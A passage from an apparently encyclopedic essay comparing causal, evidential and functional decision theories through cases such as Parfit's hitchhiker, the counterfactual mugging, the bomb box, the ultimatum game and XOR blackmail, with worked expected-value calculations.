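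Wells thinks this is a fairer test than Newcomb's problem, because the same coin determines what is in the box for everyone. He also considers the reply that an evidentialist would do as well as a causalist if she could bind herself to taking the box for free. He answers that causalists cannot bind themselves either, so this inability does not explain why only evidentialists do badly.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though the followers of EDT typically have better opportunities. He also gives his own case, in which the two groups have equal opportunities and followers of CDT end up poorer.

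According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two choosers start with different evidence. One knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light, and the other knows that she will follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If different expectations make the comparison unfair, evidentialists cannot ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. This seems right, but an evidentialist who never relied on that argument can still accept Ahmed's complaint.

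### The value of free information

The fee in Wells's case buys ignorance. In 1967 I. J. Good proved a theorem that seems to rule out such purchases, since it implies that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Let e stand for a possible finding. The theorem compares two quantities:

Value of looking first = Σ P(e) × max EU(A|e)

Value of choosing now = max Σ P(e) × EU(A|e)

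Here "max" means the value for the best act A. The first line can never be smaller than the second, because in the first the agent can choose a different act for each finding, while in the second she must choose one act for all of them. Skyrms called the theorem "beautifully lucid" and investigated how far its assumptions could be relaxed.

The second line assumes that the probability of each finding is the same whichever act she is evaluating. CDT always makes this assumption, because its weights do not depend on the act. EDT uses P(e|A) instead. In Wells's case, the light is 75% likely to be on if she will take the box for free, but only 25% likely if she will pay. EDT's values before she looks are therefore:

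EU(free) = 0.75 × 2,667 + 0.25 × (−4,000) = 1,000

EU(pay) = 0.25 × 3,000 + 0.75 × (−3,667) = −2,000

Paying for the box looks better after the buyer gets either finding, but much worse beforehand, because people who will pay get the bad finding more often. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the independence of acts and states as a requirement of the theorem, and notes that extra information can lower expected utility when this requirement isn't met.

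In *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024), Nielsen argues for the stronger claim that no theory except CDT respects the value of free information. This gives causal theorists an argument that does not depend on intuitions about boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a good theory should not make its followers avoid information because, in their view, information is a tool that an agent can disregard if it expects to be misled.

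But followers of CDT will sometimes pay to remain ignorant too. Wells shows this with Arntzenius's baseball bets, in which a perfect predictor tells a bettor whether she is about to win or lose. Wells lets her pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. If she hears that she will lose, the bet on the Yankees looks better only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win. Since her bet will lose, she must then be equally confident that she will bet on the Red Sox. She cannot have that confidence if CDT recommends the Yankees and she knows that she will follow it. Because she cannot count on betting on the Yankees after hearing the prediction, she pays the fee and then bets on them every time.

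Good's inequality does not prevent this, because it assumes that choosing a later act gives her no further evidence. In the baseball case, her choice of bet is strong evidence about the game even after she has heard the prediction. CDT's advantage therefore holds only when her later choices do not provide such evidence, and in cases with predictors they often do.

### A computer best left alone

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) argues for CDT with an example that involves no predictor. Your computer usually works well but occasionally freezes. You know nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should obviously leave it alone, and Vassend thinks this is because leaving it alone will not change the probability that it works, while tampering will lower that probability.

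He argues that EDT cannot accept both claims. In EDT's terms, they become:

P(works | leave alone) = P(works)

P(works | tamper) < P(works)

But P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to take each action, so if one is below P(works), the other must be above it. Suppose the computer gets through two weeks in three without freezing, and tampering would reduce its chance of getting through next week to one-third. If you are 10% likely to tamper, P(works) is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. Leaving the computer alone then raises the probability to 0.67, although you have done nothing to it.

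Vassend defends a version of CDT that represents an act as an intervention on a system of causes. He illustrates it with a machine that works when two parts are in the same state. If the first part is equally likely to be in either state and the second copies it 90% of the time, the machine works 90% of the time when left alone. Setting the second part by hand breaks its link with the first and lowers the chance of a match to 50%. Doing nothing leaves that chance at 90%. Both of Vassend's claims are then true, because CDT compares what happens after each act with how the system behaves undisturbed, not with an average over what the agent might do.

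His proof works even if people have no credences about their own acts, as long as their other credences are consistent with some assignment of probabilities to those acts. But the contradiction follows only if tampering has a probability above zero. Someone certain that she will leave the computer alone could accept both claims, though she would hardly still be deliberating.

An evidentialist can object that EDT recommends leaving the computer alone anyway, since 0.67 is higher than 0.33. Vassend replies that she can no longer set her credences in the natural way. She should be able to observe that the computer works two weeks in three and adopt 2/3 as her credence that it will work next week, without first asking how likely she is to tamper with it. He adds that if she may use whatever conditional probabilities give the right answer, she could use CDT's for the smoking lesion too, and the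 theories would no longer differ.

The two-in-three record comes from weeks in which nobody tampered with the computer, so she can use it as direct evidence for P(works | leave alone) without borrowing CDT's probabilities. EDT describes the decision less naturally than CDT does, because her overall credence about the computer depends on what she might do to it, but she still makes the right choice and loses nothing.

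### When a loss counts against a theory

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that the money EDT earns in Newcomb's problem vindicates it, because its success does not generalize. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not expect a good theory to earn the most in every problem either, since someone could always design a problem that pays people for following a different theory. They object to a narrower failure, in which an agent hands over money when he could have kept it all.

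Sjölander proves a theorem that helps explain how this can happen to someone who follows CDT. Under his assumptions, people who follow CDT do at least as well on average as people who follow any theory that recommends one fixed act. One assumption is that the theory people follow affects their utility only through what they do. That assumption fails here because the buyer's reasoning affects the seller's forecast, and so what she puts in the boxes.

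Many philosophers accept Dutch books as evidence of irrationality, and some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility depend on them. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd for a causal theorist to accept those arguments but dismiss a Dutch book against causal decision theory. A Dutch book is usually disturbing because it exposes an inconsistency in how the agent values things. Here, the buyer values one of the boxes at $1.50 or more while he is choosing and at $0.75 once he has chosen it, although he has learned only what he chose.

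Wells's evidentialist is inconsistent in a similar way. Before looking at the light she hopes to take the box for free, and after looking she prefers to pay. She knew in advance that she would change her mind whatever the light showed, so it is not very satisfying for her to explain the change by saying that she has learned something about the box.

Her loss is still less troubling than the buyer's in one respect, because EDT would recommend leaving Wells's game if she could do so for free before it began. She would miss a chance to gain $1,000 on average but lose no money. The buyer can decline the boxes for free on Tuesday, but CDT recommends buying one anyway. Anyone who can predict him slightly better than chance therefore has a reason to keep making the offer.

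## Parfit's hitchhiker and promises to a mind reader

The buyer who pays on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes loses money because he foresees his choice but cannot commit to a different one. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller can die because of the same inability, even if she follows EDT.

A driver finds a woman dying in the desert. He will take her to town if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him, but he will have no way to make her pay once they arrive. He will leave her behind if he thinks she would not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares value her survival at $1,000,000 and assume that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

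Parfit (1984) told a milder version in *Reasons and Persons*. His car breaks down at midnight, and a stranger could drive him home for a reward that Parfit can pay only on arrival. Parfit cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, so the stranger needs no special powers to detect a false promise.

### Why CDT and EDT leave her in the desert

Suppose the driver has brought her to town. Paying would cost her $1,000 and could not affect a rescue that has already happened, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT also recommends keeping it, because she knows she is safe and her credence that he rescued her is therefore 1 whether she pays or not. She is like a chooser in Newcomb's problem who has already looked inside the opaque box.

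The hitchhiker can work all this out in the desert. Deciding to pay would save her, but Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do what she knows she will not do. If she knows that she will follow CDT or EDT in town, she knows that she will refuse to pay, and the driver can probably tell. If a free rescue is worth $1,000,000 and being left behind is worth nothing, her 1% chance of a free rescue is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

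If she could sign an enforceable contract before the driver judged her, her expected payoff would be 0.99 × 999,000 = $989,010. CDT and EDT would both recommend paying up to $979,010 for the contract, because signing it would make the driver far more likely to rescue her. Once she reached town, both would recommend getting out of the contract if she could.

The driver only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If his accuracy is a for both payers and refusers, being someone who pays is worth 999,000a and being someone who refuses is worth 1,000,000(1 − a). The first is higher whenever a is above about 0.50025. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, notes that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough.

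### The same choice with transparent boxes

The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if he expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since she can already see the million. If she follows either theory, a predictor who knows this leaves the second box empty, and she gets $1,000.

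| Traveller | Payoff | Chooser | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches town and pays | $999,000 | Sees the million and leaves the thousand | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches town and refuses | $1,000,000 | Sees the million and takes both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Stays in the desert | $0 | Sees an empty box and takes the thousand | $1,000 |

The chooser's payoffs are each $1,000 higher than the traveller's, and adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which choice is best. Yet many people think that the traveller should pay and that the chooser should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may picture the money left in the box more vividly in the chooser's case and death more vividly in the traveller's, or that the traveller seems to be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But this sensitivity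 also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for their own view, because if gratitude explains why we want her to pay, we can learn little from the case about an agent who cares only about money and survival.

### Constrained maximization and resolute choice

The philosopher David Gauthier defended keeping such promises in the 1980s. MacIntosh (2022) summarizes his test, under which the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aims of people who obeyed it. People who break promises whenever it benefits them miss out on useful agreements, because others can often recognize them. Gauthier therefore recommended constrained maximization, which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements with people who will do likewise, even when breaking one would bring a greater benefit. On his view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's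 interest. The traveller benefits from being trustworthy, so it is rational for her to pay.

However, a disposition that was once useful can become harmful. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes how this forced Gauthier to revise his view. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if, when the agent acquired it, she had good reason to expect it to benefit her. This would cover dispositions that have since proved disastrous, so he added that she must still have reason to think that acquiring it made her life go better. But suppose a man's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, and he will now be killed if he ignores a new threat. The revised view still implies that he should ignore it. Parfit suggests that Gauthier should require the disposition to be in the agent's interest when she acts.

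The first two versions recommend paying the driver. The third does not, because once the traveller is in town, being trustworthy costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, unless she is negotiating with someone else at the time. So the change that deals with harmful dispositions also removes the reason to pay.

In an early argument, Gauthier claimed that the ordinary theory of self-interest implies that people should believe his theory instead. Parfit reports another objection to this argument, from Shelly Kagan. The two theories conflict, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, it does not matter what it implies people should believe.

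Yudkowsky and Soares face a similar objection. They argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas CDT would advise an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas with predictors. A causal theorist can regard this as advice to acquire a useful trait, even though the trait may be irrational. In Parfit's example of "rational irrationality", a man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane so that a robber cannot coerce him. Taking the drug is rational even though it leads him to act irrationally, such as by burning his own manuscripts.

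Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) concerns plans instead of dispositions. A sophisticated chooser, in his terms, predicts what she will prefer later and rejects any plan she would abandon. A sophisticated traveller would therefore reject the plan to accept the ride and pay for it. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because she adopted it. McClennen argued that resolute people do better by their own standards, since they can carry out good plans without using resources to bind themselves.

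It is hard to explain why a resolute traveller would pay in town when she would prefer to keep the $1,000. If adopting the plan makes her value completing it at more than $1,000, CDT also recommends paying, so she does not need a new theory. Otherwise she acts against her own preference. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that this can still be rational. One is that a rational agent may decline to reconsider a plan. Another is that she may follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads her to choose something she does not prefer.

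### FDT at the cash machine

FDT recommends paying without appealing to a promise, a plan or a change in what the traveller values. Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as different quantities to maximize when choosing an act a:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V) is expected utility, x is what the agent has observed, P is her credences, and G is a graph showing what depends on what. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one item in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

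CDT applies this operation to the act, while FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure on inputs P, G and x.

The theories also use the observation differently. EDT and CDT treat x as settled, so they give no weight to possibilities that x rules out. In FDT's formula, x only identifies which output to set. The traveller is at the cash machine, so the relevant output is her procedure's answer to the question of whether to pay once she is safe in town. The calculation has three steps:

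1. Set the answer to "pay". The driver's judgment in the desert depended on this answer, so there is a 99% chance that he took her to town and a 1% chance that he left her behind. The expected value is 0.99 × 999,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $989,010.
2. Set the answer to "refuse". There is now a 1% chance that he misjudged her and gave her a free ride, and a 99% chance that he left her behind. The expected value is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,000.
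3. Choose the answer with the higher value, which is to pay.

She knows she is in town, but she includes the desert in her calculation because her procedure's answer also affected what happened there. For the transparent boxes, if she would take the thousand on seeing an empty box, the same method gives an expected $990,010 for leaving the thousand when the box is full and $11,000 for taking both boxes.

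In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe FDT as departing from CDT in two ways, by choosing a decision rule instead of an act and by using logical instead of physical causation. They find that only the first difference matters for the transparent boxes. A version of CDT that chose a rule without taking the observation as settled would also leave the thousand.

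The same is true of the traveller, because her character affects the driver's judgment by ordinary causation, through her face and voice. Someone can therefore accept the argument for paying without believing in logical dependence. But in the dilemma against an exact copy, according to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent who recognizes only physical causation will defect even if she chooses a rule.

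### The counterfactual mugging

A policy specifies what to do in each situation an agent might meet. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory, and Vladimir Nesov described the counterfactual mugging, a case that shows how much such a theory can require of an agent.

A predictor who never errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns about the game after the coin has landed tails, and she will never play again. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because paying would cost her $100 and get her nothing. Before the toss, the two policies had these values:

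EU(pay on tails) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = $4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = $0

An updateless agent and a follower of FDT therefore both hand over the $100. This is harder to accept than paying the driver, because the traveller has received something for her money, whereas this payment could have benefited only the agent herself, and only if the coin had landed heads.

An updateless agent uses what she learns, because she chooses a policy that can specify a different act for each thing she might learn. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises the worry that she would ignore new information. In his example, someone expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. If she judges the options by her earlier credences, it seems that she should still choose avocado. Abram Demski, who defends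 updateless choice, replies that she should use her earlier credences to judge policies, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy all along. In most situations this gives the same result as ordinary updating. The results differ when what she would do in one situation affects how well she does in another.

The theory still has to specify which of the agent's earlier credences to use. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a long calculation whose answer is odd or even. If the answer is odd, it could never have been even, so the value of paying depends on how much arithmetic we assume the agent's earlier self had done. A wholly updateless agent may also be stuck with a policy that her earlier self chose out of ignorance.

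CDT can sometimes recommend paying without any of this because, as Neal points out, the chooser may be the predictor's simulation. If an agent who sees tails thinks it 50% likely that she is a simulation run because the real coin landed heads, and she wants the real person to have the money, CDT values paying at 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in one simple decision problem, CDT cannot recommend the policy that was best in advance under any of a broad class of theories about how an agent should estimate which copy she is.

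### Taking the box with the bomb

MacAskill objects that FDT can recommend a terrible loss that the agent knows how to avoid. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left-hand box is free, and the right-hand box is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, he told her that he had expected her to take the right-hand box and so had put a bomb in the left-hand one. Nobody else is alive, and she will never face another predictor.

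FDT recommends that the agent take the left-hand box and burn to death, because if her procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each act would bring about should choose the act with the best result.

The example is ambiguous because it does not specify whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, an updateless agent who sees one can take the right-hand box without affecting the forecast. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she saw a bomb.

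Demski replies that the description of the problem implies that other outcomes were possible, and that we should judge the agent's policy by how well it does across all of them. A policy of taking the left-hand box saves her $100 almost every time and kills her once in a trillion trillion times. By that standard it is the better policy unless avoiding such a death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her.

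Guaranteed Payoffs already rules out paying the driver, since the traveller in town knows exactly what will follow from paying and from refusing. Anyone who accepts FDT's reason for paying has therefore rejected the principle, and the bomb case only makes the consequences of rejecting it worse. But most people find FDT's verdict in the bomb case much harder to accept, which suggests that they want the traveller to pay for some other reason, such as gratitude or respect for promises.

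Schwarz (2018), who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls the theory's advice about transparent boxes "insane", because he thinks how the agent came to face a full box doesn't affect what she should do now. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

Schwarz also denies that FDT's followers simply do better. Among people who have reached town, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 richer. Among people the driver finds in the desert, those who would pay do better by $979,010 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the second comparison, and say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they know of. A problem is fair, in their sense, if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. They concede that they cannot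 yet define fairness precisely. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that critics do not hold other ways of making decisions to this standard. That may be so, but without a precise definition, the claim about fair problems is hard to test.

One of Schwarz's examples involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT follower in his position would have no children and be happier. A commenter objected that if every ancestor had reasoned this way, the story would require an infinite line of them. Schwarz replied that he meant the father's choice was only probably the same, which avoids the regress. A defender could add that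 FDT followers are more likely to be born in such families, but it is odd for a man who already exists to count this as a benefit.

### When two processes compute the same function

FDT's advice depends on whether the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, and MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two machines compute the same function if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right.

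A defender of FDT can answer that the choice of description does not matter here, because under either description a person who knows the convention can work out what one calculator will show from what the other shows, and an agent needs only that kind of link to a predictor. This answers the calculator example, but perhaps not MacAskill's broader worry that almost any complicated process could count as running the agent's procedure, given enough freedom in matching up states. FDT needs a rule that excludes contrived matches, but there is no agreed rule.

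MacAskill adds that most predictors would not need to model anyone's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could forecast choices from nationality alone, and FDT would then recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggests that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the intuition for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor works.

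The driver raises the same difficulty. If he watches the traveller's face while she asks herself whether she would really pay, his judgment depends on her answer, and FDT recommends paying. If he trusts anyone with an honest face, his judgment doesn't depend on her answer, and FDT recommends keeping the money. A real driver probably does some of both. MacAskill objects that FDT's advice must then switch abruptly as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. But every theory that maximizes expected utility switches its advice when one option's value overtakes another's, so a sudden change is not a problem in itself. FDT could avoid an arbitrary switch by weighing the probability that her answer influenced him. With the figures above, paying is better if that probability is more than about one in a thousand, assuming he would have rescued her even if her answer had not influenced him.

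### Supposing that the procedure gave another answer

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of the impossible suppositions FDT requires, such as supposing that a procedure that outputs "pay" outputs "refuse" instead. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they derive whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT worked that way, "the procedure outputs refuse" would imply both that the driver rescued the traveller and that he did not. MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic might contain no atoms, and therefore no driver.

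Schwarz identifies a further gap in FDT. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and a different act in another. When the agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended something else here, the theory does not specify whether she should hold its recommendation in the other problem fixed. If she should not, FDT might recommend an act here because of the benefits of choosing differently in the other problem.

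Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent only needs to know how a particular forecast would change if her procedure gave a different output, which people are reasonably good at judging. She does not need a general theory of impossible suppositions.

They also argue that CDT is no better off, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act, so CDT also requires her to imagine acts that she cannot perform. Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal theorist considers taking one box, she imagines a possible situation in which her decision procedure recommends taking one box, and no mathematical truth has to change.

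Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who would pay. This is an ordinary supposition, since some possible agents would pay and others would not. Demski makes the related point that an agent choosing updatelessly can compare policies without supposing anything impossible, provided the problem has a single agent and definite initial probabilities. The hitchhiker and the counterfactual mugging with a real coin are problems of this kind. So the objection is serious for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, but it does not undermine the case for paying the driver.

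### Which disposition, which policy, which act

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is which disposition the traveller should have. In the desert, being disposed to pay makes her much more likely to live, so a causal theorist can recommend that she acquire this disposition if she has time. MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT that judges dispositions, rules and acts separately by their effects. On this view, she should be disposed to pay, but refusing is still the right act in town. Schwarz would instead change what she values. If she valued keeping her word at more than $1,000, CDT would recommend paying and the driver would believe her.

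The second question is which policy was best from some earlier point of view. For the traveller, it is again to pay. The counterfactual mugging shows that this is a separate question. A person who first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails has no causal reason to become someone who pays, because the disposition would now cost her $100 and gain her nothing. Yet paying was the best policy before the toss. Schmied argues that global CDT cannot recover this policy if the coin is deterministic, because heads was never a real possibility.

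The third question is which act is rational now. Yudkowsky and Soares try to answer it using their answers to the other two. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. But a commitment works by removing an option or penalising it. A traveller who has made no commitment can still refuse to pay, and refusing leaves her $1,000 better off. The argument therefore also needs the premise that an act is rational if it belongs to a rational policy, which Parfit denied in his reply to Gauthier.

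Schmied thinks defenders of FDT could give up that premise and keep nearly all of their practical advice. They could describe the theory as an account of which commitments to make, and recommend one general commitment: to act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to acting. Someone who succeeded in this would pay the driver, and so would be rescued, but could still call the payment irrational. In an exchange on Schmied's blog, a commenter compares this to the conflict between judging acts by their consequences and judging them by the best rules. Schmied himself believes that paying really is the correct act.

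## Threats and division of a sum with a predictor

The driver who finds the hitchhiker asks a fixed price, so he only has to predict whether she will pay it. When two parties must also agree on the price, a prediction about one of them can change how much the other offers. The usual model for this is the ultimatum game. An experimenter puts up $10, and a proposer offers the responder a whole number of dollars from it. The proposer keeps the rest if she accepts, and both get nothing if she refuses. They play once.

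Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* treats this as a model of trade between people who have nobody else to trade with. If a car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer, a sale creates $3,000 of value, which they can divide by agreeing on a price in between. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

### An offer of one dollar

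CDT recommends accepting any positive offer, because refusing leaves the responder with nothing. EDT recommends the same, because she has already seen the offer and her answer is no longer evidence about it. A proposer who can predict her answer will offer $1 and keep $9. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, describes the same result for purely self-interested players. This division is unfair but Pareto efficient, meaning no other division would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

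Now suppose the proposer thinks the responder may refuse anything below $5. If he thinks she will accept $1 with probability c, offering $1 is worth $9c to him, while offering $5 is worth $5. He does better with the fair offer when c is below 5/9, so she only has to seem more than 4/9 likely to refuse $1. If she holds out for $9 instead, giving in leaves him only $1, so he does better by offering $1 unless she seems more than 8/9 likely to refuse it.

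An updateless responder takes this effect into account even after she sees the offer. Against a proposer who follows CDT and can predict her perfectly, her best policy is to refuse anything below $9. He would rather have $1 than nothing, so he offers her $9. If instead the proposer follows FDT and the responder follows CDT or EDT, he offers $1 and she takes it. The players share the full $10 in both cases, but the larger share goes to the responder in the first and the proposer in the second.

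If both players follow FDT, neither result is guaranteed. If a proposer gave $9 to every responder who had committed to refusing less, many responders would make that commitment, so he has a reason not to give in. A responder likewise has a reason not to give in to a proposer who never offers more than $1. Arbital calls this "precommitment warfare" and reports no formal solution to it.

### Refusing just often enough

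Yudkowsky has suggested an informal solution. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. She might base this on the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds to the total across all the orders in which the parties could join. Here whoever joins last adds the whole $10, and each party is last in half of the orders, so each party's share is $5.

A responder who refused every offer below $5 would leave both players with nothing if the proposer honestly believed that $4.99 was fair. But if she accepted lower offers, a proposer who predicted this would make them. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an offer of q dollars, when q is less than 5, with a probability slightly below 5 / (10 − q). At exactly that probability, the proposer would expect (10 − q) × 5 / (10 − q) = $5 from any unfair offer, so the slightly lower probability makes him expect slightly less than he would get from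 a fair one. For example, she accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he expects just under $5 from trying to keep $6. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that the responder does not try to wipe out the proposer's entire expected gain, since he may have made an honest mistake.

Arbital makes the rule exact by raising 5 / (10 − q) to the power 1.01. The table compares the result with acceptance rates Arbital quotes from an experiment on people.

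| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer expects from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more harshly than the rule requires. Arbital suggests that this may make sense when a proposer cannot tell responders apart. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some accept it with a probability of 90%, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is lenient, he does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering an even split. The rule's narrow margin therefore deters only a proposer who can predict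 the individual responder.

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found in 2003 that people accept $2 far more readily when they know the experimenter did not let the proposer offer more. According to Arbital, this suggests that people behave rather like agents who expect others to reason about them, because refusing an offer cannot discourage a proposer who had no choice. But someone who follows CDT and resents deliberate unfairness would behave the same way, so the finding does not show which theory people follow.

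The rule works only if the proposer cannot predict how the responder's dice will fall. If he could, he would ask for $6 only when she was going to accept. She must also turn down the $4 when the roll requires it. CDT and EDT both recommend taking the money at that point, so to refuse she needs to be updateless, to have bound herself in advance, or to care about something besides money.

Yudkowsky's rule also loses money when the two disagree about what is fair. If he sincerely believes that he deserves $6 and she believes that each deserves $5, they lose the whole $10 about 17% of the time, or $1.68 on average. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto efficient while giving the parties no incentive to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky's rule allows some waste so that neither side gains by exaggerating its fair share.

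A proposer can use the same method against a responder who insists on $9. If he offers her $9 with a probability below 5/9, and $1 otherwise, she expects less than $5 from insisting. Arbital recommends this kind of resistance against a robot designed to reject anything less than $9, but not against a field that yields a disappointing harvest. Nobody made the field that way to get a better deal, so refusing the harvest would not discourage anyone.

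### The letter about termites

A blackmailer can also profit from predicting how someone will respond. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a case called XOR Blackmail, named after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, then predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and would refuse. The letter explains all this. She receives it and must decide whether to pay.

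| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Since she has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that her house is sound, and refusing that it is infested. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment cannot affect the termites and costs $1,000 whether they are there or not. FDT also recommends refusing, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

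If p is the probability of termites, the average losses are:

Payers: 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Refusers: 1,000,000p

When p is 0.1, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000. Both groups have termites equally often, but payers also give the predictor $1,000 whenever their houses are sound. Levinstein and Soares's formula deducts the $1,000 from payers in every case, although a payer with termites never gets the letter. This does not change which policy is better.

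EDT recommends paying even if the predictor is not very accurate. Suppose p is 0.1, he is right only 51% of the time, and the letter reports his prediction instead of guaranteeing what she will do. Given the letter, her credence in termites is then about 9.6% if she pays and 10.4% if she refuses. Multiplied by $1,000,000, the difference is worth about $7,200, which is more than the $1,000 she would pay.

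The tickle defence does not help her. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT recommends paying even if she understands her own motives perfectly and already expects to pay, because the evidence comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters. MIRI therefore considers the case a more exact test of EDT than the smoking lesion. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that it shows that EDT recommends managing the news, but they prefer their own case of the prisoner and the red light, which needs no exotic predictor.

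An evidentialist can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is the familiar dispute about which people to compare, but siding with the payers is harder here because their only advantage is that the predictor sends them letters when their houses are sound. A better reply for the evidentialist is that EDT would recommend refusing if she chose a policy before the letter arrived, since adopting that policy is no evidence of termites and saves $1,000(1 − p) on average. So the case is an objection to using EDT after learning about the letter, not to counting evidence as a reason. She can avoid the objection by becoming updateless, but she would then have to accept the odder consequences of updatelessness, such as paying in the counterfactual mugging.

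### A threat that depends on the victim

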